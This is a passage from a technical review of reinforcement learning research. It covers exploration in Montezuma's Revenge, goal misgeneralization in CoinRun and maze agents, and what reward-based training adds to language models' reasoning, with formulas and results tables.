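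Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, measured the consequences in two ways. They took checkpoints of an agent, trained each of them for a fixed number of steps to reproduce the outputs of a random network, and recorded the remaining error. A higher error means that the checkpoint is worse at learning something new. They also measured the feature rank, which estimates how well an agent could tell situations apart by adjusting only its last layer. If the rows of the matrix $\Phi$ hold the activations just before that layer in $n$ situations, the feature rank is

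$$\hat{\rho} = \left|\left\{\sigma \in \mathrm{SVD}\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\Phi\right) : \sigma > \varepsilon\right\}\right|$$

This counts the independent directions in which the size of the activations exceeds $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If every situation produced a multiple of the same list of activations, the rank would be 1, and adjusting the last layer could only scale all the estimates by the same factor.

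The ability to fit random targets declined modestly in most games, including some with frequent rewards. Among the games they examined closely, feature rank fell consistently only where rewards were rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, it collapsed most dramatically in an agent with many separate outputs, each trained toward zero. Lyle and colleagues explain this with a simplified model that has infinitely many fixed outputs and no reward, in which the activations at time $t$ are

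$$\Phi_t = e^{-t(I - \gamma P)}\,\Phi_0$$

Here $P$ contains the probabilities of moving from one situation to another. Because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the activations shrink to zero in every situation. Real networks have few outputs and keep changing their weights, so the formula illustrates the pressure toward collapse but doesn't predict how fast a given agent will collapse.

The researchers' remedy, InFeR (Initial Feature Regularization), adds ten outputs $g_i$ and trains them to match a scaled copy of what they produced before training began:

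$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InFeR}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_{i=1}^{10}\left(g_i(x;\theta) - 100\, g_i(x;\theta_0)\right)^2\right]$$

Here $\theta_0$ are the network's random starting parameters. These targets only stop the network from mapping everything to the same point. They contain no information about keys, ladders or good play.

InFeR greatly improved the score of Rainbow, a stronger successor of DQN, in Montezuma's Revenge. It also helped a simpler agent that explored by random actions and had never scored without it. Over the last 40 million of its 200 million training frames, this agent outscored the unmodified Rainbow, which explores less naively. Random exploration must have reached the key now and then, or there would have been no reward to learn from. Without InFeR, the simpler agent's network presumably could no longer learn from those few successes.

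Feeding the last layer extra random features did not help, so the benefit comes from how InFeR affects the earlier layers. InFeR slowed learning in some other games, such as Asteroids, but a wider network reduced or removed most of that slowdown. Lyle and colleagues consider a high enough feature rank necessary for progress but not sufficient. Feature rank measures the network's capacity to make distinctions, not whether it makes the ones that matter.

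### Paying for novelty

Another approach is to reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, used a fixed random network $f$ and a second network $\hat{f}$ that learns to predict its outputs. The bonus for a screen $x$ is the prediction error:

$$b(x) = \left\|\hat{f}(x) - f(x)\right\|^2$$

The second network's error is small for screens like those it has trained on and large for unfamiliar ones, so the agent receives a bonus for entering a new room long before it finds treasure there. To the researchers' knowledge, this was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. It occasionally completed the first level.

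Novelty bonuses can also mislead an agent. It may keep earning them from something that changes at random, such as a television showing static, because the changes never become predictable. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) instead rewards learning progress. Its agent reached a nontrivial score in Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while random network distillation took 50 million. According to the paper, most methods based on novelty bonuses still fail to score in the game at all.

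### Returning before exploring

*Go-Explore* (2019) instead addresses the problem that an agent may find a promising place and then fail to get back to it. The method keeps an archive of situations it has reached, returns directly to one of them and explores from there. Once it has a successful route, it trains a policy to follow that route reliably. The version without knowledge of Montezuma's Revenge scored over 43,000 points, almost four times the previous best.

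With human knowledge added, the average score rose above 650,000. A later version, in *First return, then explore* (2020), substantially beat the human record of 1.2 million. But the added knowledge includes concepts the agent would otherwise have had to learn. *TopoExplore* (2026), which reuses Go-Explore's scheme, reads the level, the room, the keys and the player's position directly from the game's memory. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also starts with five facts that people defined, such as whether the player has the key, and tests its agent only in the first room.

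Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, reached higher scores than earlier methods that used no such knowledge. Their search runs groups of random players in parallel. When a player loses a life, the program restarts it from the position of the most successful survivor, breaking ties in favour of the survivor with the least familiar screen. The search failed when this preference was removed.

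The search doesn't train a policy. To train one, the program starts an agent near the end of a successful route, where the next reward is close, and moves the starting point back along the route as the agent improves.

| Method | Average score | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0 | Nothing |
| Random network distillation (2018) | 8,152 | Novelty bonus |
| BYOL-Hindsight (2023) | About 14,500 | Novelty bonus that allows for randomness |
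| Go-Explore, no game knowledge | 43,791 | Archive of situations |
| Go-Explore, with game knowledge (2019) | Over 650,000 | Archive sorted by room, keys and position |
| Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) | 196,312 | Search for unfamiliar screens, then training backward |

The experiments used different conditions. For example, Go-Explore searched a version of the game without randomness, while Mhammedi and Cohan's version sometimes repeated the previous action by chance. Mhammedi and Cohan's method also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier situation, which is often impractical with a physical robot. Agents can now score well in Montezuma's Revenge, but those that can't restart the game at will and are given no human knowledge of it score far lower.

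### How much credit the goal deserves

Capture the Flag agents acquired many concepts even though their stated goal gave them only one result per game. This contradicts the claim that only dense feedback makes a system's concepts grow, if "feedback" means the reward for that goal. If it includes every training signal, the case supports the claim, because the agents learned to play only with frequent rewards for events.

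With InFeR, agents began to learn from rewards that had been useless to them, although the method did not provide dense feedback. The game's reward stayed as rare as before, and InFeR's extra targets do not distinguish good play from bad. Some failures that look like a lack of feedback may therefore occur because the network has lost the ability to respond to it. However, the evidence consists mainly of scores, and a better score does not show that the agent acquired a concept of a key or a door.

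The evolved rewards survived because they led to wins, so someone who thinks any goal can produce the concepts it needs could argue that the goal explains the added signals. It explains the evolved rewards only partly, because selection for winning could work only after people had picked relevant events and said which were good. In Go-Explore's most successful version, people supplied some of the concepts themselves.

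The goal plays a larger role in Mhammedi and Cohan's work. Novelty guides the search, but the final policy learns only from the game's own rewards, which become frequent because training starts close to them. Any concepts in that policy could therefore have come from the stated goal, once the search for novelty had brought the agent near the rewards.

In Capture the Flag, the win-only agent could help settle whether reward produces new concepts. It trained on an auxiliary task, pixel control, with almost no usable reward, so any concepts it has must come mostly from that task. Jaderberg and colleagues report probe results for an untrained network and for agents with event rewards, but not for this agent. If probes could decode the state of the flags from it nearly as well as from the FTW agent, neither winning nor the event rewards would explain much about where those concepts came from.

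## CoinRun: a reward that fits two goals

Agents in the video game CoinRun have little trouble finding reward. The agent controls a character that starts at the left of a level, jumps over pits, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and earns a reward for touching a coin. The levels are randomly generated, but the coin is always at the far right end. An agent that learns to reach the coin therefore earns the same reward as one that learns to reach the right end of the level.

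Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps. The agents earned points only by touching the coin, which gave them 10 points and ended the level. This reward is sparse, coming at most once per level, but it often separates better runs from worse ones because runs that end in a pit earn nothing. The target is also learnable, since the agents became good at finishing levels.

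However, the feedback cannot separate the two goals. Let $R$ be the actual reward, and let $R'$ be an imaginary one that pays 10 points for reaching the coin's usual spot, whether or not a coin is there. For every training attempt $\tau_i$,

$$R(\tau_i) = R'(\tau_i)$$

Training depends on the reward only through these numbers, so every update would be the same under either reward. With the same random starting network and the same random choices during training, both rewards would produce the same agent, however long it trained on these levels. Which goal the agent ends up with depends on what the network and the training method learn more easily.

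### When the coin moves

Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random reachable place to find out which goal their agents had learned. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it had been trained for a different reward.

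An agent can touch a misplaced coin by accident, so its results need to be compared with a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment, and their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple program that kept moving or jumping to the right collected it in 55.50%. The researchers think the agent did slightly better because it had learned to avoid obstacles. In one level, the coin was visible behind the agent, which kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

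Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, a policy that cannot see the coin. Even with no misplaced coins in training, their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than this policy would, so the coin may have attracted them slightly.

Across 950 images, the network's value output was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In a version where the agent could pass through the wall at the end, the value output was typically highest just before the wall, but the agent kept moving right through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The two outputs had apparently learned different substitutes for the coin, "move right" for the policy and "reach the wall" for the value, even though they share most of their network and learned from the same reward.

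### Objects inside a CoinRun network

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, had already analyzed the internals of a CoinRun network that processes one small image at a time and has no memory. They started from the activations that affect the value output, rather than choosing concepts in advance and fitting probes.

If $A(x)$ is the list of a layer's activations for image $x$, and $F$ is the rest of the network up to the value output, each activation's contribution is

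$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A(x))\,d\alpha\right) \odot A(x)$$

The calculation raises all the activations together from zero to their actual values and adds up how much each one changes the estimate along the way. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. The contributions add up to the network's estimate minus its estimate with all these activations at zero.

The researchers then compressed the layer's 32 channels into a few combinations that account for most of the contributions. They named each combination after the image patches that activated it most strongly. In the third of five convolutional layers, they found combinations for coins, buzzsaws, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The coin feature usually raised the value output. Once, a curved yellow-brown shape beside a wall activated it by mistake, and the estimated chance of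 success rose from 95% to 98% for one step.

To test two of these features, they edited the network so that later layers no longer received them. If $\mathbf{v}$ is a feature's direction in activation space, multiplying the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{\mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^{\top}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|^2}$$

removes that direction and leaves the others unchanged. The table shows how often each version failed a level, out of 10,000, and what it collided with.

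| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Each edit mainly increased collisions with the matching object, so the network uses these two features to avoid hazards. It must also detect buzzsaws in some other way, because removing the buzzsaw feature hurt performance much less than making the buzzsaws invisible.

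Buzzsaws end a run whether the agent is heading for the coin or the end of the level, so the reward favours detecting them under either goal. The coin's role is less certain. Hilton and colleagues did not remove the coin feature, and they point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. The training levels therefore do not determine how to divide the credit between the two. If the value output should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

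### From 100 levels to 100,000

The coin feature appeared in a network that had trained on a huge variety of levels. To see how much that variety mattered, Hilton and colleagues varied the number of training levels, using seven different numbers and training two networks for each. Two researchers then judged whether eight features from each network consistently picked out the same objects and affected the value output in a sensible way. The table shows averages over the two networks for each number of levels, and the feature results are also averaged over the two researchers.

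| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All 14 networks completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on. A network trained on only 100 levels seems to have memorised how many steps remained until the end, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. Memorising was enough to earn the reward, so general concepts of coins and enemies were largely unnecessary.

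This led the researchers to their diversity hypothesis, that a network usually develops understandable features for simple patterns, objects or game rules when, and only when, those things vary enough in its training. CoinRun randomises where objects are, and the features they could identify in the network were for objects. They consider the hypothesis "highly unproven". The judgements were subjective, the judges could sometimes guess how many levels a network had trained on, and the researchers stopped collecting judgements once the trend seemed clear. Features that people can't interpret may also be useful to the network, although the networks trained on few levels did poorly on new ones, which suggests that they really did lack general concepts.

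Langosco and colleagues' agents also trained on 100,000 levels, but they still ran past the coin. They learned to handle new layouts because the layouts varied, but they could have learned that the coin mattered only if its position had varied too.

### Detecting the goal without pursuing it

Together, the two studies suggest that a network can represent the coin without learning to head for it wherever it lies. But they examined different agents. Hilton and colleagues studied a network with five convolutional layers, trained for about 2 billion steps on the original version of CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues studied a deeper network, trained for a tenth as many steps on a later version of the game.

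The team that moved the coin checked this by running the earlier network in its modified game. That network also ignored the coin and reached it only by accident, so the difference in design does not explain the result. The check was informal, and the modified game was based on the later version, so more than the coin's position had changed.

The same team repeated the feature analysis on levels with misplaced coins to see whether the network still recognises a coin in an unusual place. Coins now appeared in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no feature seemed to detect them independently of their surroundings. In normal training, coins never appear in the left half of the image, so the later layers never had to learn what to do about a coin the agent had passed. The network may therefore have learned something closer to "coin at the end of a level" than "coin".

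A maze agent gives clearer evidence. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always within a 5×5 area in the top right corner. In one layer, 11 of the 128 channels track the cheese even when it is elsewhere in the maze.

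The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at a fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They could also often redirect the agent by raising just one of the layer's 32,768 activations, at the square where they wanted it to go.

Even so, the agent does not always go to the cheese. Mini and colleagues tested it in about 5,000 mazes where one branch led to the cheese and another to the top right corner, and it reached the cheese in about 71% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the number of steps to it. The agent therefore has a representation of the cheese that works outside the training area and affects its moves, but a preference for the corner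 can outweigh it.

### How often the two goals must disagree

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents ran past it much less often, and more random placement helped further. At 2%, an agent that ignored the coin would lose only about 0.8% of the total reward ($0.02 \times 0.41$) if it collected 59% of the misplaced coins in passing, as the agent of Armstrong and colleagues did. This small loss may be enough to change what the agent learns because the other 98% of levels do not favour either goal.

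*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of a level learned to collect them anywhere in the level. Training therefore doesn't have to cover every coin position, at least in this game.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how rare the informative levels can be. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is best for the substitute goal does poorly on the true one. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels is distinguishing and returns lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues only the substitute is optimal on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each distinguishing one, so its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Suppose also that training stops once a policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average. If $\alpha \leq \varepsilon$, training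 can stop with a policy that pursues the wrong goal. KataGo's blindness to rings persisted for a similar reason, since rings hardly ever affected its results in self-play.

The theorem shows only that the wrong goal is possible, so the researchers also trained agents in three simple mazes, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Standard training needed about 10% in two of the mazes, one where the cheese usually lay in a corner and one where the agent had to collect keys to open chests. About 1% was enough in the third, where the cheese usually lay on a dish. These thresholds, along with the 2% in CoinRun, suggest that no single share is enough for every task.

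The researchers then tried other methods of choosing training levels, which favour levels with high regret, meaning that the agent falls far short of the best possible return. An agent with the wrong goal has high regret on distinguishing levels, so it trains on them more often. When 1% of levels were distinguishing, all the regret-based methods succeeded in the corner maze, where standard training failed. The strongest version worked at every nonzero share they tested, but it needed a program that calculated the best possible return exactly. When the share was zero, these methods could help only if they could create distinguishing levels themselves.

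Armstrong and colleagues supplied the missing information in another way. Their method compared training levels with 50 unrewarded levels in which the coin had moved, and constructed two candidate rewards. A person then chose between two images to indicate which reward was right. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent collected 71.70% of misplaced coins, up from 59.13%. The result is hard to check because the method is proprietary to Aligned AI, a company where some of the researchers worked.

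### Colour, shape and irrelevant cues

Reward can also fail to determine which feature of an object an agent learns to follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had apparently learned to follow the colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduces this result but finds that changing the random seed can make an agent follow the shape instead. The paper traces the difference to which of the image's three colour channels the agent uses to detect the object.

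Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a larger scale. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some with one goal and others with two in succession, then offered them 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of pairs not used to fit the scores. In these mazes, shape usually mattered more than colour.

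Earlier goals also affected what agents learned later. If an agent first learned to reach a red cross and then a black one, for example, it would value crosses more but black much less than if the two goals had shared no feature. Its preference for crosses already earns the new reward, so training has little to correct. A system that already relies on one feature can therefore fail to learn to value another that fits the reward equally well.

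The same ambiguity affects language models trained with reward to use tools. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which don't. In one experiment, they added a label resembling a web index reference to every factual question. The rules "search for facts" and "search when the label appears" then led to the same behaviour on every training question. On school mathematics problems, the trained model searched 40.1% of the time with the label and 0.9% without it. A model trained without labels searched 1.5% of the time with the label and 0.1% without it.

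When the researchers instead added labels suggesting computer code to the mathematics problems, the labels did not produce a comparable habit of running Python code on factual questions. During training, accuracy had risen from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but had hardly changed on the mathematics problems. Yang and colleagues infer that a model picks up a misleading cue for a tool only once it has learned to use that tool well. The label's meaning also matters, because code labels on the factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 percentage points.

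The original reward depended only on the final answer, so a needless search did not lower it if the answer was still right. The researchers then subtracted 0.5 for every tool call that a second language model classified as unnecessary. With this penalty, the model searched in 0.2% of the school mathematics problems, both with and without the label.

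## Language models rewarded for checkable answers

A language model first learns to predict text. Gradient descent adjusts its network to give high probability to the next token in a passage, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers reward the model for solving problems only after this training. AlphaZero's network was random before its first reward, so any concept that probes later found in it had to come from its training loop. It is harder to tell what reward adds to a language model, because the model already has many concepts by the time developers start rewarding it.

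### Board concepts without a reward for winning

A network can learn about the state of a game from prediction alone. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model trained on transcripts of Othello, a board game in which each new disc flips the enemy discs it encloses. The model was given only lists of moves, without the board or the rules, and had to predict legal next moves. A move is legal only if it flips a disc, so good predictions depend on which colour is on each square. The transcripts don't include these colours, which can change many times in a game, but the model formed an internal representation of the board.

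*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) follows up on the same model and points out that the model's objective differs from AlphaZero's. The transcripts consisted of random legal moves, so representing the board helped the network predict them, but representing who was winning did not.

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) moved the experiment to chess and trained a model to predict real games one character at a time. Linear probes could read the board position from the model's activations, and Karvonen could edit the model's internal board by changing those activations. The model had also learned to estimate the players' skill, which helps with prediction because strong and weak players choose different moves. When Karvonen added a vector for high skill to the activations,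 the model won up to 2.6 times as often.

A network can therefore acquire board concepts without any reward for winning. Prediction gives it feedback on every move or character, but the concepts it learns still depend on what it has to predict. Predicting random Othello games required tracking the board, and predicting human chess games also required estimating the players' skill. Karvonen's skill vector matters for language models because it showed that his network could play better than it normally did. The network had been trained to continue the game in the transcript, however badly the players were playing. A later reward for winning might have improved its results just by making it play at its best.

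### A reward of 1 or 0

Mathematics problems with known answers and programming problems with automatic tests make it easy to reward a language model. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and weights answer $i$ by

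$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and becomes more likely, and each wrong one gets −0.58 and becomes less likely. If all eight are wrong, the rewards are equal and the group gives training no direction.

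What the model can learn from a problem therefore depends on whether it sometimes solves it already. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. To estimate it for one problem, they sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ right ones, and calculate the chance that a random selection of $k$ contains at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

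Suppose 2 of 10 answers are right. Of the 120 ways to select three answers, 56 contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is $1 - 56/120$, or about 53%, while pass@1 is 20%.

The ranking of two models can depend on $k$. Suppose a model solves one problem in 30% of attempts and another in 3%. After training with reward, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 16.5% to 45%, but its average pass@100 falls from about 98% to 50%.

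### Better on one attempt, no better on 256

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models with versions of the same models trained with reward, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better at $k = 1$, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them once $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. At $k = 128$, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of one set of mathematics problems than its trained version did.

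The table follows one of their GRPO runs, with a 7-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

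Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 with enough attempts and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a group of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

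AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model that makes a thousand attempts could get some right by luck. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems the models solved. The base model had solved seven of these. One case was ambiguous, and the model had produced at least one sound solution for five of the other six. The trained model had done so for four of six. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

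They next checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. To do so, they calculated the base model's perplexity for each solution. If $p_t$ is the probability that the base model gives to the $t$-th token, given the problem and the tokens before it, the perplexity of a solution with $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

A low perplexity means the base model gave each successive token a high probability. The trained model's solutions had perplexities similar to those of the base model's most typical solutions. The perplexity evidence is thin because it covers only two problems, with 16 solutions from each model.

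The training method helps explain these results. In this run, it sampled eight answers per problem, so a solution that the base model finds once in 256 attempts would be missing from 97% of such groups. Training therefore seldom reinforces that solution, and can eliminate it by making more common approaches more likely. With 32 answers per problem, pass@k at high $k$ improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one.

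Yue and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo Zero, which kept improving from a random start. There are so many possible texts that a random language model would almost never earn a reward, so training has to start from a model that already writes sensibly. But that model also determines which answers are tried during training. Most answers that differ from its usual output are nonsense and score 0, so training discourages them. The researchers suggest better exploration and longer interaction with an environment as possible remedies, and they leave open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

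The decline in pass@256 is less consistent than the improvement in pass@1. Yue and colleagues tried six training methods on the same mathematics problems. On new problems, three of the methods gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model's (69.2% to 69.7%, against 69.1%). On an easier set, all six did. None of these differences is large, so the experiments are better evidence that training brings no clear gain at high $k$ than that it causes a loss.

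Pass@k is also limited as evidence about concepts, because a high score shows that a model can produce a right answer but not whether it represents what makes the answer right, or whether reward changed that. Early in training, AlphaZero's network gave roughly equal probability to all 20 first moves in chess. A hundred samples from that network would include the best first move more than 99% of the time, although it had learned nothing about openings.

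### Features before and after training

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another, often after writing "Wait". They compared the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't backtrack, with those of a version that does so after training on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

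They ran the same reasoning texts through both models and calculated a vector for each:

$$\mathbf{v} = \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{before backtracking}} - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{overall}}$$

The first term averages the activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the reasoning changes course, and the second averages them over the texts in general. The base model's vector and the trained model's vector pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Adding the base model's vector to the trained model's activations made the trained model backtrack much more often, but adding either vector to the base model had no such effect.

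The base model therefore already represented something that comes before backtracking, and training taught the model to act on it. Ward and colleagues don't know what that something is. The direction is active in many places where no backtracking follows, and the model sometimes backtracks without it, so it is probably one of several causes. They tested only one model, which had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1 (distillation). DeepSeek-R1 had learned from reward, but the tested model had not, so the result is only indirect evidence about what reward does.

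In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) directly compared the two kinds of training, using nine pairs of base and trained models. Four of the trained models had learned from reward, four by distillation, and one by imitation followed by reward. For each pair, they used activations to sort the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. They then found a vector for each category that pushed the base model toward the trained model's next token.

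They used these vectors to build a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while the trained model processes the same text. When the two models predict different next tokens, the trained model's activations determine the category, and the program adds that category's vector to the base model's activations. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the trained model, the base model must already have been able to do most of the individual steps.

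The hybrids closed about 76% of the gap in accuracy for the four models trained by reward, and about 11% on average for the other five. The table shows two pairs that start from the same 32-billion-parameter base model.

| How the trained model learned | Test | Base model | Hybrid | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | School mathematics | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Reward | Competition mathematics | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
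| Distillation | School mathematics | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| Distillation | Competition mathematics | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

In the pairs trained by reward, the program changed the base model's activations at only 5–12% of tokens, so it could hardly have supplied the answers itself. Choosing categories at random closed only 20–28% of the gap in the two pairs where the researchers tried it, and random vectors made the base model worse. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reward mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches it new ones.

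The evidence for this is weaker on harder problems. For the two largest models trained by reward, the hybrid closed only 49–60% of the gap in competition mathematics, and the remaining gap could partly reflect new abilities. The trained model also determines where to intervene and what to add. Knowing when to check a result may itself require a concept that the base model lacks, such as "this step is probably wrong". That judgement comes from the trained model in the hybrid, so the hybrid's success doesn't show that the base model had the concept.

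*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) concludes that training for reasoning reorganises a model's reasoning as a whole. It treats reasoning as a sequence of hidden states and finds that they are more richly organised after training, in models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Transplanting the dynamics of these states into base models improved their results on difficult problems. The conclusion is compatible with Venhoff and colleagues' result if the reorganisation consists largely of new rules for when to take familiar steps.

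### Combining skills the model already had

Training on combinations of skills gives some of the clearest evidence that reward can add an ability. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a language model functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if $f$ reverses a string and $g$ doubles each letter, then $f(\text{abc})$ is "cba" and $g(f(\text{abc}))$ is "ccbbaa". The model first learned the individual functions by predicting text, then trained with reward.

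Reward for single functions made the model better at those functions but did not teach it to combine them. After being rewarded for simple combinations, the model could solve combinations it had never seen, including some with more functions than any in its training. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's basic steps. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects.

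Yuan and colleagues argue that the pass@k conclusion holds only for tasks the base model already does well. If the base model solves most problems within 256 attempts, training can do little to raise the share solved. On their own task, where the base model found combinations difficult, they report gains that would be unexpected if the pass@k conclusion applied.

*OMEGA* (2025) reported less success with combinations. It used reward to train models on pairs of mathematical skills. The models often exceeded 69% accuracy on each skill, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings.

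*Select and Improve* (2026) describes its result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. Its problems are chains of calculations in a finite number system, where each calculation uses the previous result. Training with reward greatly improved the model's results on chains of three to five calculations if it had first imitated examples with two. The same training produced no improvement if the model had imitated only single calculations, even though it could do every step.

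Task difficulty might explain the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues' model trained on simple combinations, which it could presumably solve sometimes. A model that has never linked two calculations may fail every chain of three to five, and so score 0 on all its answers. The two-part examples would then have helped by making the first successes possible. Researchers could test this by leaving out the examples and starting the training with reward on two-part chains.

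Work from 2026 supports training on tasks that combine skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* finds that rewarding combined tasks also improves the single skills, while rewarding single skills may not be enough to teach a model to combine them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* attributes the gains from reward on unfamiliar tasks to models recombining familiar steps.

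Both sides could accept that description and still disagree about whether a recombination is new, just as they could about AlphaZero's queen sacrifice. The string experiments show that the model's behaviour changed, but they don't show whether the combination became easy to read from its activations. Probes fitted before and after training could test that.

### From no successes to nearly all

The case that reward produces new abilities is strongest when a model starts with no successes. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argues that prolonged training with reward can expand what a model can solve. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites *ProRL*'s results on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the base model had done poorly. But it points out that such evidence often comes from large, mixed sets of training problems, which make it hard to tell why a model improved.

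They therefore based a set of puzzles on Manufactoria, a 2010 video game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a row of coloured marks, and the player builds a factory to process them. Some parts of the factory remove the front mark and choose the robot's route by that mark's colour, while others add a mark to the end of the row. Sun and colleagues invented a programming language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so a language model could not have seen solutions in its training text. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept exactly those robots whose marks contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

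A model with 4 billion parameters made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles in this family and failed every time. Since all 12,800 attempts failed, its average chance of success was probably below 0.03%. Training with a reward of 1 for a fully correct factory and 0 for anything else produced no improvement.

The researchers then gave partial credit based on the share of test robots a factory sorted correctly. This score rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but fully correct factories were still extremely rare. The researchers then switched back to the strict reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of factories were fully correct. After that, the success rate rose sharply, and the final model solved all the test puzzles within the allowed attempts.

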